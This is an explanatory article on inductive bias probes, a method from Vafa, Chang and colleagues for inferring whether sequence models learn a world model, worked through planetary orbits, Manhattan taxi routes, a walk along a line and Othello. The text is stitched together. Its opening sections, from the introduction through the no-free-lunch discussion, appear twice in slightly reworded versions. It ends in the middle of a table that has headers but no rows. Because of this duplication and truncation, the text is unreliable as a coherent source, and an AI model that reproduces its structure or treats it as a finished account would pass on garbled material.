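# Inductive bias probes: inferring a sequence model's world model from how it adapts to new tasks

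## Why test a model by how it adapts

An inductive bias probe tests whether a trained sequence model behaves as if its predictions were based on a particular picture of the world. The tester adapts the model to many small new tasks and checks which picture fits its predictions on unseen inputs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. In the paper's best-known result, a model predicts the positions of planets almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect), yet after further training to predict gravitational forces, its predictions fit formulas unrecognisable as Newton's law.

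### Sequence models and states

A sequence model takes a list of items (tokens) and predicts the next one. The tokens can be pieces of words, moves in a board game or the coordinates of a planet at regular intervals. Most large sequence models today are transformers, neural networks that use all the earlier tokens at once to make each prediction. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the developer feeds the model many sequences and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to improve its predictions. The training data contain only the sequences, with no description of what produced them.

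There are two common ways to adapt a pretrained model to another task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing training on a smaller dataset for the new task. Prompting with examples leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts some worked cases into the model's input, followed by a new case, and the model completes the pattern. Both methods turn a dataset into a rule for answering new cases, so Vafa and colleagues treat the pretrained model itself as a learning algorithm. Given a dataset $D$ of inputs and outputs, it returns a function $\hat{m}_D$ that assigns an output to every possible input, including those not in $D$.

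A world model here is a set of states plus a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input sequence to one state, which contains whatever matters about the input. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board, so different move orders that lead to the same board have the same state. For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. This definition requires less than the one common in robotics and reinforcement learning, which the survey *World Models* (2026) gives as a model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. An inductive bias probe doesn't need actions, only a claim about which inputs share a state.

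### Kepler's laws and Newton's

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicts a planet's position very accurately, but it doesn't explain why planets move that way.

Isaac Newton supplied one from two laws. His second law of motion, $F = ma$, relates the force on a body to its mass and its acceleration. His law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$:

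$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Let $m_1$ be the planet and $m_2$ the sun. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration towards the sun, $G m_2 / r^2$. Anyone who knows the planet's position and velocity can now compute the acceleration, move the planet forward a small step, and repeat; Kepler's ellipse comes out. The planet's own mass has cancelled along the way. So the path of a light planet around a heavy sun carries almost no information about the planet's mass, although the force on the planet is proportional to it.

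Kepler's ellipse and Newton's equations agree on where the planets will be next, but Newton's equations also apply to other problems. Mass, distance and force are not specific to planets, so the equations also work for a cannonball, the moon's pull on the tides or a satellite on its way to another planet, which are the examples in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an article about the research. Kepler's ellipse includes neither force nor mass, so someone who knew only the ellipse could not solve these problems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes predicting what happens next from capturing the mechanism that makes it happen. Testing only predicted positions cannot show whether a model has captured the mechanism.

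### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Besides asking a new question, the tester has to know how to interpret the answers. Any small dataset is compatible with many functions, and a learner has to choose one. Its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner knows whether six of the eight taste good and must guess the other two. The six known bowls fit all four remaining possibilities equally well (both good, neither good, only the first, only the second). Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both bowls right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, its error is one half, the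 same as for a coin flip or for a learner that guessed the exact opposite.

Wolpert (1996) proved the general version, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, given any two learning algorithms, each has lower expected error than the other outside the training data on equally many possible target functions. The reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that no amount of observation gives us a reason to infer anything about objects we haven't observed.

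Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the claim, sometimes drawn from the theorem, that all learning algorithms are equally good. I think they are right on the mathematics, because the theorem's average gives every possible world the same weight, which amounts to assuming in advance that learning is impossible.

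## Why test a model by how it adapts

An inductive bias probe tests whether a trained sequence model behaves as if its predictions were based on a particular world model. The tester adapts the sequence model to many small new tasks and checks whether its guesses on unseen inputs fit that world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. In the paper's best-known result, a model predicts the positions of planets almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect), yet after some further training to predict gravitational forces, its answers fit formulas that do not resemble Newton's law.

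### Sequence models and states

A sequence model takes a list of items (tokens) and predicts the next one. The tokens can be pieces of words, moves in a board game or a planet's coordinates at regular intervals. Most large sequence models today are transformers, neural networks that draw on all the earlier tokens at once to make each prediction. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the developer feeds the model many sequences and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to improve its next-token predictions. The training data contain only the sequences, with no description of what produced them.

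There are two common ways to adapt a pretrained model to a new task. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for that task, which changes the weights. Prompting with examples leaves the weights unchanged. The user gives the model some worked cases followed by a new one, and the model completes the pattern. Both methods turn a dataset into a rule for answering new cases, so Vafa and colleagues treat the pretrained model as a learning algorithm. Given a dataset $D$ of inputs and outputs, it returns a function $\hat{m}_D$ that assigns an output to every possible input, including those not in $D$.

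For an inductive bias probe, a world model is a set of states plus a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input sequence to one state. The state is whatever matters about the input. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board, so different move orders that lead to the same board share a state. For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. This definition is less demanding than the one common in reinforcement learning. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model in that field as one that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. An inductive bias probe doesn't need actions, only a claim about which inputs share a state.

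### Kepler's laws and Newton's

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicts a planet's position very accurately, but it doesn't explain why planets move that way.

Isaac Newton supplied one from two laws. His second law of motion, $F = ma$, relates the force on a body to its mass and its acceleration. His law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$:

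$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Let $m_1$ be the planet and $m_2$ the sun. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration towards the sun, $G m_2 / r^2$. Anyone who knows the planet's position and velocity can now compute the acceleration, move the planet forward a small step, and repeat; Kepler's ellipse comes out. The planet's own mass has cancelled along the way. So the path of a light planet around a heavy sun carries almost no information about the planet's mass, although the force on the planet is proportional to it.

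Kepler's ellipses and Newton's equations agree on where the planets will be next, but Newton's equations also apply to other problems, because mass, distance and force are not specific to planets. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an article about the research, gives the examples of a cannonball, the moon's pull on the tides and a spacecraft on its way to another planet. Someone who knew only Kepler's ellipse could not solve these problems, because it includes neither force nor mass. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes predicting what happens next from capturing the mechanism that makes it happen. A test that checks only predicted positions cannot show whether a model has captured the mechanism.

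### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

A tester who asks a model a new question also needs a way to interpret the answers. Any small dataset is compatible with many functions, and a learner has to settle on one. Its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to settle on.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to explain the difficulty. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose a learner knows whether six of the eight taste good and must guess the other two. The six known bowls fit all four remaining possibilities equally well (both good, neither good, only the one, only the other). Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Its average error is therefore one half,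 the same as for a coin flip or a learner that always guessed the opposite.

Wolpert (1996) proved a general version, the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected error outside the training data on equally many possible target functions. The reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that observation gives no reason to infer anything about objects beyond experience.

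The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible world with equal weight, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald say amounts to assuming in advance that learning is impossible. They therefore reject the conclusion some readers draw from it, that all learning algorithms are equally good. The theorem still supports a more modest conclusion, that any procedure that turns data alone into predictions must have an inductive bias. In some methods, the user states this bias explicitly by choosing a class of candidate functions before learning starts. A pretrained network has no such explicit statement of its bias, which depends on its architecture, its pretrained weights and the fine-tuning recipe. The practical way to find it is to fine-tune the network on some examples from a new task and look at its predictions for the rest.

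A world model rules out some functions. If two move sequences lead to the same board, no function of the board can give them different outputs. Vafa and colleagues infer that when a few examples fit many functions, a learner that has picked up the world model should learn functions of the state, and that the functions it does learn show what structure it relies on. The theorem supports only part of this inference, because it guarantees that a learner has some bias but not that the bias corresponds to a simple set of states. A network might rely on a mix of shortcuts that has no short description. The tester therefore has to propose a world model and check whether the learner's bias matches it.

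### Three ways to look for a world model

The most direct check is to give a fixed model many sequences and count how often its predicted next token is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied this for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They proved that a model which gets the legal next tokens exactly right after every valid sequence has recovered all the rules, but near-perfect performance proves very little. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

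The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers took the start and end points of real rides, computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy"), and random walks. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. For trips absent from the training data, 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible.

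The researchers then looked more than one turn ahead. Two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination are in the same state, so the same continuations should be legal after both. Routes in different states should have different legal continuations, and a good model should reproduce those differences. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

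| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear readout finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | True differences between states found | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states and handles detours, but for half the states it treats two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the model's routes, the map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from true routes, with errors added at the same rate, was much closer to Manhattan.

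So a careful check of outputs can expose a bad map, but it would not help tell Kepler's laws from Newton's. A model that predicts orbits perfectly passes every test on positions, however far ahead, because these tests only cover the task it was pretrained on.

Linear readouts, which most papers call linear probes, examine the model's activations instead (the intermediate numbers the network computes). The researcher runs the model on many inputs, records its activations, and trains a linear map to predict some quantity from them, such as the current intersection, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this idea in a rival definition. They say a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified description of the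 world. They define world models by internals because behaviour can mislead. A lookup table could give perfect answers about tic-tac-toe boards, but it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. They also require that the same kind of simple function not already work on the raw input, because otherwise the network has learned nothing of interest.

Because a readout is trained separately from the model, its success shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The taxi models fit this concern. The readout found the right intersection more than 90% of the time, even though the models' routes failed after a few detours.

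A failed readout can also mislead. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear readouts recovered the board from a transformer trained on Othello moves, while linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that the success of a linear readout depended on how the squares were labelled. A linear readout reached about 75% accuracy when it labelled each square black, white or empty, and 99.5% when it labelled them "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move. When they pushed the activations along the readout's directions to flip a disc, the predicted moves matched the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the push. This partly answers Belinkov's objection, because it is good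 evidence that the network uses the board to predict moves. It leaves open whether a copy of the network fine-tuned on another task would also use the board there.

To test a model by how it adapts, the tester makes up many small datasets whose outputs depend on the input only through its state in a proposed world model, adapts a fresh copy of the model to each, and checks its predictions on held-out inputs. Only the grouping of inputs into states matters, so two descriptions that group inputs the same way get the same result. But the result is always relative to the proposed world model, and a poor score does not by itself show what the model relies on instead. Fine-tuning also changes the model. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that it can corrupt physical knowledge that a readout would have found in the frozen model, in which case a bad result after adaptation is weak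 evidence about what the model contained before.

### Earlier tests based on adaptation

Before the orbit experiment, researchers had already studied models by how they adapt. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on deliberately ambiguous data. In one task, every sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". A model could fit the training data equally well by learning the grammatical rule (the verb form) or the superficial one (the word order). The two rules gave different labels for the test sentences. The researchers scored the models from 1 (always the grammatical rule) to −1 (always the superficial one) over 20 such tasks.

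They pretrained twelve models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and also tested the public RoBERTa, which had seen about 30 billion. In control tasks without ambiguity, most of the models learned the grammatical features well, even those with little pretraining. On the ambiguous tasks, only the 30-billion-word model consistently leaned towards the grammatical rule, and it still chose the superficial one much of the time. The 1-billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples contradicted the superficial one, while the models with 10 and 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. So the models needed far more data to generalise by a grammatical feature than to have it available, a difference that a readout alone would have missed.

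In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) used the speed of adaptation as evidence about cause and effect. For example, rain causes people to open umbrellas. A model can represent this with the chance of rain and the chance of umbrellas given rain, or with the chance of umbrellas and the chance of rain given umbrellas. Both versions fit data from a single climate equally well. If the chance of rain then changes, the first version only has to update that chance, while the second has to update all its parameters. If each variable takes $N$ values, that means $N-1$ parameters against $N^2-1$, or 9 against 99 when $N = 10$. In simulations with $N = 10$, the version with the correct causal direction adapted faster, and the gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With plenty of new data both versions fit equally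 well, which is a reason to use small datasets when testing how a model adapts.

The result turned out to depend on what changes. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) confirmed that the correct version adapts faster when the cause changes. When the effect changes (say, somebody hands out umbrellas whatever the weather), they found cases where the wrong version adapts faster, although in one of their set-ups the correct one still did better on a balanced mix of changes. The inductive bias probe examines the adapted model instead of the speed of adaptation, but the tester still has to choose the new tasks, and the result can depend on that choice.

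## The method step by step on a walk along a line

The simplest case Vafa and colleagues tested is a walk along a short line. In an article from MIT, Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out each move as right, left or stay. A listener who hears only the calls has to work out where the frog is, without knowing how many lily pads there are.

The line has between two and five positions, and every walk starts at position 1, the left end. The tokens are L (one step left), R (one step right) and a third token for staying put. Every move is legal except L at the left end and R at the right end. At each step, a simulator picks uniformly at random from the legal moves, until the walk has 100 moves. The training set had 10 million tokens (100,000 walks), and the researchers held out another 100,000 tokens. They pretrained a separate model for each length of line.

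The state is the current position. Because illegal moves never occur, the rule that assigns a sequence $x$ to its state is a simple count:

$$\phi(x) = 1 + (\text{number of R in } x) - (\text{number of L in } x)$$

The sequences "R, stay" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2, so they share a state, while "R, R" ends at position 3. Each prefix of a walk counts as a separate input, so one walk of 100 moves supplies 100 inputs.

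A model predicts better in pretraining if it tracks the position. At either end of the line, the best possible prediction gives the two legal moves a probability of one half each. Anywhere else, it gives all three moves a probability of one third each. A model can only detect that the walk has reached an end if it has tracked the position through the middle.

### From random labels to predictions

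The test itself is a loop:

1. Flip a fair coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1. On a line of five, the flips might give positions 1 to 5 the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.
2. Sample 100 sequences and give each one the label of the position where it ends. The result is a consistent dataset, meaning that the outputs depend on the input only through its state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these 100 examples, so that it outputs a label for a sequence.
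4. Run the fine-tuned copy on held-out sequences and record whether it outputs 0 or 1 for each.
5. Start again with new coin flips and new examples, until there are 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned copies.

All the copies receive the same held-out inputs, so the tester can compare their answers and see which pairs of inputs tend to get the same label.

The labels are random because a meaningful task could favour a shortcut. If the task were to tell the right half of the line from the left half, a learner could do fairly well from the last token alone, because a sequence that ends in R is more likely to end on the right. With random labels, a shortcut like this may still work on one dataset by chance, but the effect averages out over many datasets. Position is the only property of a sequence that always determines its label.

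The datasets are small but contain enough information for this task. With five positions, 100 examples give an average of 20 per position, so a learner that groups sequences by position will see every position's label many times and can label all the held-out sequences correctly. If a fine-tuned copy gives different labels to two sequences that end in the same position, a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain it.

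### Two scores for pairs of inputs

Vafa and colleagues sampled 2,000 held-out inputs and compared the predictions in pairs. Write $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$ gives to input $x$. There are two averages to compute, one over pairs that share a state and one over pairs that don't:

$$A_{\text{same}} = \mathbb{E}_D\,\mathbb{E}_{\,i,j:\ \phi(x_i)=\phi(x_j)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(x_i)=\hat{m}_D(x_j)\}\big]$$

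$$A_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_D\,\mathbb{E}_{\,i,j:\ \phi(x_i)\neq\phi(x_j)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(x_i)=\hat{m}_D(x_j)\}\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they don't, so each average is a rate of agreement. Before rescaling, the score for respecting state (R-IB) is $A_{\text{same}}$ and the score for distinguishing state (D-IB) is $1 - A_{\text{diff}}$.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Input A is "R, stay", input B is "R, R, L" and input C is "R, R". Five fine-tuned copies label them as follows.

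| Input | Position | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B share a state and agree on four of the five datasets, so $A_{\text{same}} = 0.8$. Both should have the label of position 2 in dataset 3, but the copy for that dataset mislabeled one of them. A and C agree on three datasets and B and C on two, so $A_{\text{diff}} = 0.5$.

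An agreement of 0.5 across states is the best result. The labels of positions 2 and 3 come from separate coin flips, so they match half the time, and so do the predictions of a learner that gets every label right.

Neither formula contains the correct label, so a copy that swapped 0 and 1 in every prediction would get the same scores as one that made no mistakes. The scores measure which inputs a learner treats alike, and accuracy affects them only indirectly.

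A useless predictor can get a perfect score on either R-IB or D-IB alone. A predictor that always outputs 1 has a perfect R-IB because it gives the same label to every pair of inputs that share a state, but it also gives the same label to inputs in different states. A predictor that flips a new coin for every input gives any two inputs the same label half the time. That is the ideal rate for inputs in different states, so its D-IB is perfect, even though its labels carry no information about which inputs share a state.

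### The scale of the published scores

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores before publishing them, but their paper describes the scale inconsistently. In the caption to the results, 1 is perfect performance and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. In the appendix, they reverse these values, with 0 for perfect accuracy and 1 for random guessing, but they also write there that large values mean a stronger bias towards the state. This matches the caption, so higher scores are better.

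The appendix gives no formula for the rescaling. The simplest one that fits the caption is

$$\text{R-IB} = 2A_{\text{same}} - 1, \qquad \text{D-IB} = 2\,(1 - A_{\text{diff}})$$

The published numbers can't be raw agreement rates. If 400 inputs share a position and each gets a 0 or a 1, agreement is lowest when the outputs split evenly, and about half of the pairs still agree. A raw R-IB therefore can't fall noticeably below 0.5, but the published scores for the walk go down to 0.244. The table shows what several imaginary learners would score on the inferred scale.

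| Learner | Agreement, same state | Agreement, different states | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Flips a coin for each input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Uses only the last token | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Worked example above | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Uses the position perfectly | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last-token learner gives one random label to all sequences that end in L, another to those that end in R and a third to those that end in "stay". The scores in its row are calculated for a line of five positions, after enough moves that the starting point no longer matters. Neither score looks terrible, even though the learner doesn't track the position.

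A good way to read the two scores together is to add them. On this scale,

$$\text{R-IB} + \text{D-IB} = 1 + 2\,(A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{diff}})$$

A learner that ignores the state has the same agreement rate for both kinds of pair, so its two scores add up to 1, whether it is constant, random or something in between. The sum exceeds 1 when the learner agrees more often on same-state pairs than on different-state pairs. Vafa and colleagues use the ratio $\text{R-IB}/(1-\text{D-IB})$ for a similar purpose, and it also equals 1 for a learner that ignores the state. The ratio has no upper limit and rises steeply as D-IB approaches 1, so the gap in agreement, $A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{diff}}$, is easier to compare across models. The gap runs from 0 for a learner that ignores the state to 0.5, or 50 percentage points, for a perfect one.

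### Results for five architectures

The researchers compared five kinds of network. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. An LSTM is a recurrent network with added gates that control what the memory keeps and drops. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs, called state-space models, that also carry a fixed-size memory along the sequence. The transformer has no such running memory.

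Each architecture has some inductive bias before pretraining. To separate this from the effect of pretraining, the researchers also fitted networks with random starting weights to the same kind of small dataset. These are the "untrained" models in the table, which gives the scores for five positions with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns give the agreement gap in percentage points, calculated from the published scores using the inferred scale.

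| Architecture | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained | Gap, untrained | Gap, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 (0.026) | 0.574 (0.026) | 0.749 (0.027) | 0.803 (0.032) | 5 | 19 |
| LSTM | 0.456 (0.028) | 0.782 (0.021) | 0.718 (0.031) | 0.921 (0.030) | 9 | 35 |
| Transformer | 0.268 (0.027) | 0.483 (0.031) | 0.742 (0.028) | 0.677 (0.034) | under 1 | 8 |
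| Mamba | 0.260 (0.026) | 0.571 (0.023) | 0.771 (0.027) | 0.866 (0.029) | 2 | 22 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 (0.026) | 0.617 (0.021) | 0.785 (0.026) | 0.864 (0.029) | 1 | 24 |

The untrained transformer and both untrained Mamba models have scores that add up to almost exactly 1. This is expected for networks that have not been trained on the walk, and is some further evidence that the inferred scale is right.

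Pretraining raised R-IB by more than 0.2 in every architecture, many times the standard error. So the models carried some information about the position over from next-token prediction to the new tasks. The LSTM carried over the most. Its fine-tuned copies gave the same label to 89% of same-state pairs and 54% of different-state pairs, compared with 100% and 50% for a perfect learner.

The transformer's two rates were 74% and 66%. Its D-IB was lower after pretraining than before, but the drop is about one and a half standard errors and may be noise. Its gap of 8 points is closer to the imaginary last-token learner's 2 points than to the LSTM's 35. This doesn't mean the transformer uses the last token, because many other shortcuts would also produce a small gap.

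### More positions and the transformer's weak result

All five architectures did well on the shortest lines and worse as the researchers added positions. Peter Chang, one of the researchers, told MIT that the bias towards the true state was "pretty good" with two or three states and diverged from there. (The article also describes the change as adding dimensions, but the walk always stays on a line and only the number of positions grows.)

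Part of the reason is probably that a short line is easy to follow without counting. With two positions, the last move other than "stay" determines where the walk is: position 2 after an R, position 1 after an L. With three positions, a final R can end at position 2 or 3, so the model has to look at earlier moves. On lines of two or three positions, each position also has its own set of legal next moves. On longer lines the middle positions share the same set, and this kind of overlap matters again in Othello.

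The transformer scored below the other four architectures throughout. Yet on the line of five, the top next-token predictions of all five architectures were legal 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues take such results as evidence that a model can predict sequences well without appearing to learn the world model behind them.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, however, because staying put is legal at every position on the line. A program that always predicted "stay" would also be right 100% of the time, so the legal-move test can't show that the transformer follows the walk, just as it couldn't for the random Connect-4 player. A stricter test would check whether the model assigns R a probability of zero at the right end of the line and one third in the middle. If a transformer passed this test and still had a gap of 8 points, it would be a much clearer case of knowledge that fails to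 carry over.

The architectures that did better have a structural advantage on this task because the new position is always the old one plus the latest move. A network with a running memory can learn one small update and apply it at every step. A transformer has to work out the position from the whole history each time, for example by comparing the number of Rs and Ls among up to 100 tokens. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers need more training data than recurrent networks to learn to track a state across sequence lengths. All five architectures in the walk experiment had the same 10 million tokens, so the transformer's low score may mean that it needed more data, and does not show a fixed limit of the architecture.

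### Which inputs share a state, and how a model encodes it

Researchers who use linear readouts have to make awkward choices, such as how complex the readout may be. Vafa and colleagues argue that their method avoids these choices because it examines how a model learns.

The formulas use $\phi$ only to decide whether two inputs share a state, so the tester could number the positions from the right or write them in binary without changing either score. With a readout, the tester has to choose whether to predict the position as a single number or as five yes-or-no answers, and a network might pass one version and fail the other.

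But the way the network encodes the position can still affect the result. Suppose a network stores the position as one number that grows from left to right. Fine-tuning could then easily teach it a cut-off, with one label up to some position and the other label beyond it. A labelling like 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has no single cut-off and would be harder to learn. The share of possible labellings that are constant or have a single cut-off shrinks as the line gets longer, from all 4 with two positions to 6 of 8 with three, 8 of 16 with four and 10 of 32 with five. A network that stored the position perfectly in this form could therefore score worse on longer lines because the random labels become harder for it to fit.

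I doubt that this explains the transformer's result. A network that learned the wrong cut-off would still give the same label to every sequence that ends at a given position, so the error would mainly lower D-IB, but the transformer's R-IB is low as well. A wrong cut-off could account for some of the general decline as the line gets longer. Scoring the datasets with cut-off labels separately from the others would be one way to check.

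Independent coin flips also ignore the distance between positions. A learner that confuses position 2 with position 3 is penalized as much as one that confuses the two ends of the line, even though the first has a much better idea of where the walk is. This is tolerable with five positions. But the positions and velocities of planets vary continuously, and two inputs almost never share exactly the same state, so the version of the method for orbits has to measure how far apart the predictions are.

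## Othello: models that track legal moves more than the board

Two different Othello boards sometimes allow exactly the same next moves, so a model can predict the legal moves in those cases without knowing the exact board. Similarly, a model can predict the legal moves in the middle of a long line without knowing its exact position.

### The game and the ten-move openings

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A game has at most 60 moves, one for each square that starts empty, and each token records the square just played. The tokens don't include colours or flips, so a model has to work out both to reconstruct the board.

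Vafa and colleagues pretrained the same five architectures on 20 million games and held out another 3.8 million. According to the paper's table, the share of top predictions that were legal moves ranged from 99.2% for the RNN to 99.9% for the transformer and both Mamba models. The main text gives about 90%, which seems to be a mistake.

The test follows the same loop as for the walk, except that a coin flip sets the label for each board instead of each position. Choosing the inputs is harder because Othello has so many boards that two randomly sampled games almost never reach the same one unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A learner could then score well by giving the same label to every reordering of the same moves, without working out which discs flip.

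To prevent this, the researchers listed every legal ten-move opening, randomly picked a board that many of them reach, and took all the legal reorderings of the moves that lead to it. This gave 210 openings on the same ten squares. The order of moves affects which discs flip, so these openings can end on different boards, and a learner that only detects reorderings would wrongly treat those boards as the same.

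If the paper's appendix describes the inputs completely, this safeguard has a flaw. The inputs include every prefix of the 210 openings, 2,100 in total. Each move adds one disc, so prefixes of different lengths always lead to different boards, and about 90% of random pairs differ in length. A learner that gives one random label to each set of occupied squares would therefore merge at most 10% of the pairs with different boards. On the scale inferred for the walk, it would score 1 on R-IB (respecting state) and at least 0.90 on D-IB (distinguishing state) without computing which discs flip. Comparing only sequences that fill the same squares would fix this.

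### Scores for the five architectures

The table gives the scores, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns again give the agreement gap in percentage points, where 50 is perfect.

| Architecture | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained | Gap, untrained | Gap, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 (0.016) | 0.632 (0.023) | 0.990 (0.002) | 0.797 (0.023) | 11 | 21 |
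| LSTM | 0.438 (0.030) | 0.563 (0.030) | 0.681 (0.031) | 0.610 (0.034) | 6 | 9 |
| Transformer | 0.708 (0.022) | 0.703 (0.025) | 0.843 (0.021) | 0.624 (0.033) | 28 | 16 |
| Mamba | 0.303 (0.016) | 0.682 (0.021) | 0.929 (0.009) | 0.728 (0.027) | 12 | 21 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 (0.019) | 0.653 (0.022) | 0.896 (0.016) | 0.694 (0.029) | 18 | 17 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. This is too strong if it means the board plays no role, because every pretrained model has a positive gap. They also conclude that all the models do worse on Othello than on the line of five positions. This holds for the LSTM and the Mamba models, but the transformer and the RNN have wider gaps on Othello.

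The transformer's results are awkward for the method. Pretraining left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB by more than five standard errors. The untrained transformer has the widest gap of all ten networks, although its only Othello data were 100 labelled examples. If the scores measured how much a network relies on the board, pretraining on 20 million games would have made the transformer rely on it less.

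The gap in the safeguard may partly explain this. Before training, a transformer spreads its attention fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so its output probably depends more on which moves occurred than on their order. That would make it resemble the learner that detects reorderings. The untrained RNN, whose memory depends heavily on order, has the lowest R-IB in the table. Repeated inputs may also help the untrained networks. Othello has only four legal first moves, so the 210 one-move prefixes contain at most four different sequences, and any network gives identical sequences the same label. The paper doesn't mention removing repeats.

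Another possible reason is that D-IB penalises sensible guesses. In Othello, unlike on the walk, 100 examples probably leave some boards unlabelled. A reasonable learner would give such a board the label of the most similar one it has seen, but D-IB counts this as a failure to distinguish the two, however similar they are. Pretraining may have taught the transformer which boards are alike, which could lower its D-IB.

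### Transfer to meaningful tasks

The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on three tasks that are meaningful in Othello. In Majority Tiles, the network predicts after each move whether black or white has more discs. In Board Balance, it predicts whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half of the board. Edge Balance concerns black's discs on the edge squares. All three answers depend only on the board, so a network with a bias towards the board should learn them more easily. The table gives each network's accuracy.

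| Architecture | Majority Tiles, untrained | Majority Tiles, pretrained | Board Balance, untrained | Board Balance, pretrained | Edge Balance, untrained | Edge Balance, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
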